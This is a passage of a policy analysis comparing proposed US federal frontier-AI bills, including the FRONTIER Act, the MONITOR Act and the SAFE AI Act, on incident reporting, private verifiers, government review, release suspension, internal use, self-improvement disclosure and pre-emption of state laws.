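The table applies the five questions from the first section to each bill. It draws on the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and on MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act. For the other two bills, it relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

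| Bill | What triggers access | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Who checks it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An incident, a quarterly deadline, a release or an official's order | Reports and summaries; verifiers also see internal records, staff and systems | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask; the public sees edited versions | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
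| MONITOR Act | A planned release | The model, for evaluation | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned internal or outside use, or an incident | The model, a safety framework and incident reports | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties |
| American AI Security Act | A first release or a substantial modification | Access to the model, and information on training, safety tests and release plans | NSA | NSA | In general, no lawful release |
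| AI Risk Evaluation Act | A request from the Energy Department | Code, training data, weights and architecture | Energy Department | The department, with outside experts where feasible | No lawful release, and at least $1 million a day |

### What the FRONTIER Act would add to state laws

The FRONTIER Act copies much of California's SB 53, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it covers more incidents. Under SB 53, a developer has to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if somebody is injured or killed. The federal bill drops that condition. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it had occurred.

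OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach counted as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define, this rule would have required a report by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before the company told anyone in Australia. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the reporting section does not require a developer to warn the victim. A short clause requiring notice to the affected organisation would solve this.

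The bill's duties increase with the size of the company.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Incident reports, and a public report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Registration, a published safety framework, a yearly audit and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
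| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. A developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to send its summaries on a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. The Under Secretary could also set the format of the reports, which might prevent one-page summaries with no useful information.

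The bill is inconsistent about whether officials receive the full report of the yearly audit. One clause gives them the auditor's report with the company's redactions, but another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form, which includes that report. Officials need the full version because a company is most likely to redact the details of its weakest defences.

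### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

1. The verifier gets the records, staff interviews and access to systems that it reasonably needs, including for models the company uses only internally.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
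3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.
5. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

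This would give officials much more information than California's summaries do. They could also demand the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, or order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding.

The weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier. METR's Rif Saurous has described the "soft pressure" that auditors feel to stay on good terms with AI companies, and a verifier that depended on one large client would feel it too. The bill offers some protection. The report reaches the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes before officials see it. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

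The standard that verifiers would apply is vague. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't explain how to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Two honest verifiers could disagree, and a company would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit may persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but their main incentive to work carefully would be keeping their licence.

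The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or outside use, which avoids the problem of developers paying the evaluators who test their models. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer, whose bill also relies on officials, argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter when testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because an evaluator who doesn't know which steps are hardest can't tell whether the model's answer is dangerous.

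Capacity is a less convincing reason to prefer the government, because it has few testers and developers pay better. Government evaluators are also more exposed to political pressure than private verifiers. White House officials objected to one director of CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, after four days. Private verifiers would still face some pressure, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses them.

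Congress could have private verifiers do the long work of reading records and interviewing staff, while a smaller group of officials with security clearances ran the weapons tests and repeated a sample of the verifiers' other tests. Verifiers would have less reason to please their clients if they knew officials might repeat their work. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement, but its extra assessments would also go through private verifiers.

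### Documents, code and weights

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the government obtain the most information. On request, and without a formal investigation or any suspicion, a developer would have to give the Energy Department any materials it needed for its testing programme, which could include the underlying code, training data and model weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the duty covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the department could change this definition only with Congress's approval.

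The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has more experience guarding secrets than most agencies. But the bill has no section on how officials must store or protect the information they collect. Congress could improve the bill by making tests on the developer's own computers the normal method and requiring written reasons for any request to copy weights.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can examine a company's systems, but the company can impose reasonable security rules if they are narrowly designed to protect confidential information. For the yearly audits, the company can forbid copying or note-taking and require auditors to read files on its premises. If a restriction materially limits a verifier's assessment, the verifier must describe the restriction in its report, so officials would know what the verifier had not seen.

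### The power to stop a release

A government can use information about a dangerous model only if it has some way to respond. The five bills give the US government very different powers to respond.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is mainly a means of collecting information, with a heavy penalty for refusing to provide it. It would ban a developer from releasing a model only if the developer did not join the programme and supply what the department asked for. A developer that did both could release the model even if the tests went badly. The department would give the company a report on the risks and, within 360 days of the bill becoming law, advise Congress on permanent rules.

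The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

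The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 gave the company no details of the danger. Under this bill, the secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. But an official might still avoid these requirements by using export controls and giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

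Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval for every covered release. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that voluntary promises won't last because a company that slows down for safety is at a competitive disadvantage. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although no published rule makes developers wait for permission. Requiring approval lets officials act before a model can do harm outside the company. Unless the law sets a deadline, it also lets them delay a product without formally refusing it, as in China.

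The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards, so a company would have more influence over what counts as safe enough.

Anthropic has proposed a weaker power in a draft bill. In October it confirmed that it was showing the draft to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.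 Charlie Bullock, who has defended early reporting, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) remarks that none of the disclosed incidents has caused that much harm. The power could still be useful, because the test concerns what a model might soon do. But the lack of such incidents suggests that Commerce could rarely prove its case without good access to the developer's records. Anthropic's draft would help by requiring tests, incident reports and regular outside evaluations. It would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June, so the company has an interest in this part of the bill.

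### The American AI Security Act's 30-day review

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would set deadlines for both the government and the company. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The June executive order already lets companies offer models for review for up to 30 days, but review under the bill would be compulsory.

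Suppose a company gives the NSA a new model and the required documents on 1 March.

| What the NSA does | When the company can release the model |
|---|---|
| Finishes by 31 March and recommends no changes | Once the review is complete |
| Finishes by 31 March and recommends changes | In general, after making the changes |
| Extends the review and finishes by 30 April | As above, up to 30 days later |
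| Misses its deadline | Without waiting for the NSA |

The rule in the last row prevents officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but it also means that a staff shortage could let a dangerous model through. Several companies might submit models in the same month, and the hardest cases would take the longest. Even if the NSA missed the deadline, it would still have had access to the model and the company's test results, and could warn other agencies.

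The Commerce Department's rules would have to specify when the 30 days begin. If they began when the company sent its first file, the company could gain by supplying the rest slowly. The period should start only when the NSA has everything it needs, and it should pause whenever the company is late in answering.

Frequent releases would add to the work of reviewing models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart, so a full 60-day review of the second model would have taken up most of that time. A model that was only cheaper to run should not need another full review, so the delay caused by the bill would depend largely on the definition of a "substantial" modification.

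### Internal use and AI that builds AI

The NSA's review would come too late if a company used a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement also applies to releases. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department could ask for information as soon as a developer took steps to start training, but the bill's ban covers only models that leave the developer's custody.

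The FRONTIER Act's summaries, verifiers' work and emergency orders would all cover a company's internal use of its models. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would require officials to test a model before the company's own staff could use it in their work.

Some bills written in response to the 2026 incidents would not cover them. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to report certain incidents and keep the ability to shut systems down, but it covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

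Lawmakers are especially interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, so that federal officials could better understand AI's role in this work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If officials learned that a model was doing most of a company's research, they could expect faster progress and ask whether people still checked the results.

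The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, would let federal evaluators request a company's internal measurements of AI-driven development, according to his office. These would include estimates of how much work the company had completed without human review, and the methods behind the estimates. The methods matter because a company could get very different numbers by counting the share of code that a model wrote, the share of experiments that a model planned or the share of changes that nobody read.

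*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would also add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on the pace of improvement, officials would need the kind of measurements Whitesides wants, and companies would then have a reason to understate them. Companies might report more honestly at first if there were no limit, which is an argument for collecting the figures early.

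### Delay and smaller firms

Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has warned that the United States could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". She was talking about differing state laws, but critics can make the same argument against a federal review that holds up every release. This argument applies most to the MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act. It hardly applies to reports that a company files while it carries on working, such as incident reports, or to a verifier's examination of company records, which can happen while training continues.

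Safety advocates object to a different kind of delay, saying the laws would start too late. Suppose the president signed each of the following bills on 1 July 2027.

- The Energy Department would have to set up Hawley and Blumenthal's programme by 29 September 2027.
- The FRONTIER Act's channel for incident reports would have to open by 28 December 2027. Frameworks, registration and yearly audits would follow on 1 July 2028. Very large developers would need a verifier a year after the department licensed the first one with room for clients, possibly not before the end of 2028.
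- Most of the SAFE AI Act would begin in January 2029, after 18 months, although emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but little time to start receiving incident reports. California already collects such reports, so Congress could have the reporting duty take effect within weeks and the harder duties later.

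Compliance costs can also hurt smaller firms. A company with thousands of employees can easily assign ten people to an audit, but a start-up can't. A licence that only rich companies can afford would protect those companies from competition. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids these problems through its size tiers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that businesses that only use other companies' AI would have the lightest requirements.

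Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is harsher because it sets no minimum revenue. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model for commercial use, if the model is above the computing threshold. A five-person company that adapted a large open model for hospitals might have to join the programme or face the same minimum fine as Google, $1 million a day. Congress could exempt small firms that modify models unless the changes add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards.

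The FRONTIER Act's exemption, by contrast, is too broad. A company counts as large only if it has both high revenue and high spending, so one that spent $12 billion on models for its own research but earned only $40 million would owe no quarterly summaries. That company might deserve more attention than most, since nobody outside it would be using its models. Anthropic's policy framework, the basis for its draft bill, would cover the company because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

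The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. This would prevent an official from gradually extending the law to small firms. But computing thresholds go out of date, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold while keeping the revenue and spending tests fixed.

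### Should a federal law override state laws?

Pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, has caused more public argument than any of the reporting duties. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with pre-emption before he persuaded Trahan, according to LawAI, a think tank. Their first draft, in June, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and override California's law on training-data summaries, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

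Houchin defended the draft as a clear national standard in place of fifty different laws. The overlap between the three state laws partly supports her argument.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum into a maximum, because states could no longer respond to new dangers. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, also opposed it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaces.

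The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the override to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which satisfied some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. But the sponsors' summary still lists the three state laws as ones the bill is meant to override. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* also criticizes the bill for dropping the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Without them, an employee could lose their job after telling the Under Secretary about a hidden incident, while SB 53 protects employees who work on safety.

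If the override began when the president signed the bill, California might have to stop collecting summaries months before the federal government was ready to receive them. The bill should keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

In November Trahan proposed what she called a federal floor, under which federal law would replace only weaker state laws. The MONITOR and SAFE bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants Utah and other states to have room to set their own safeguards. Anthropic's draft would still override some state laws. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether its own bill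 is strong enough to replace state laws.

A federal floor preserves state experiments but gives up part of the benefit of a single system. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline for most incidents would presumably be preempted, while New York's 72-hour deadline might remain in force and require a second report. A court would find it harder to decide whether a yearly public audit is stronger or weaker than a confidential assessment every six months.

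Congress could reduce the duplication by letting states set stricter standards but having companies file each report once, with the federal government, which would pass it to the states. The FRONTIER Act already includes provisions that would let state attorneys general receive federal reports and sue companies that break the reporting rules. But states might reasonably refuse to rely on the federal government alone, because a president cancelled the last federal reporting programme on his first day in office.

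### Where the bills stand

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

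| Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The July bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft on which the sponsors have sought comments |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
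| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January and unpassed bills will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is writing another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

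President Trump is the main obstacle to enacting a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Trump has since called demands to slow AI down "negative forces" and relied on the voluntary accord. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override a veto. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

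Reporting duties are more likely than licences to attract those votes. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Republicans have sponsored at least one version of four of the five bills, including Hawley's, which would require the most information. The MONITOR Act, which includes licences, has had no Republican sponsor.
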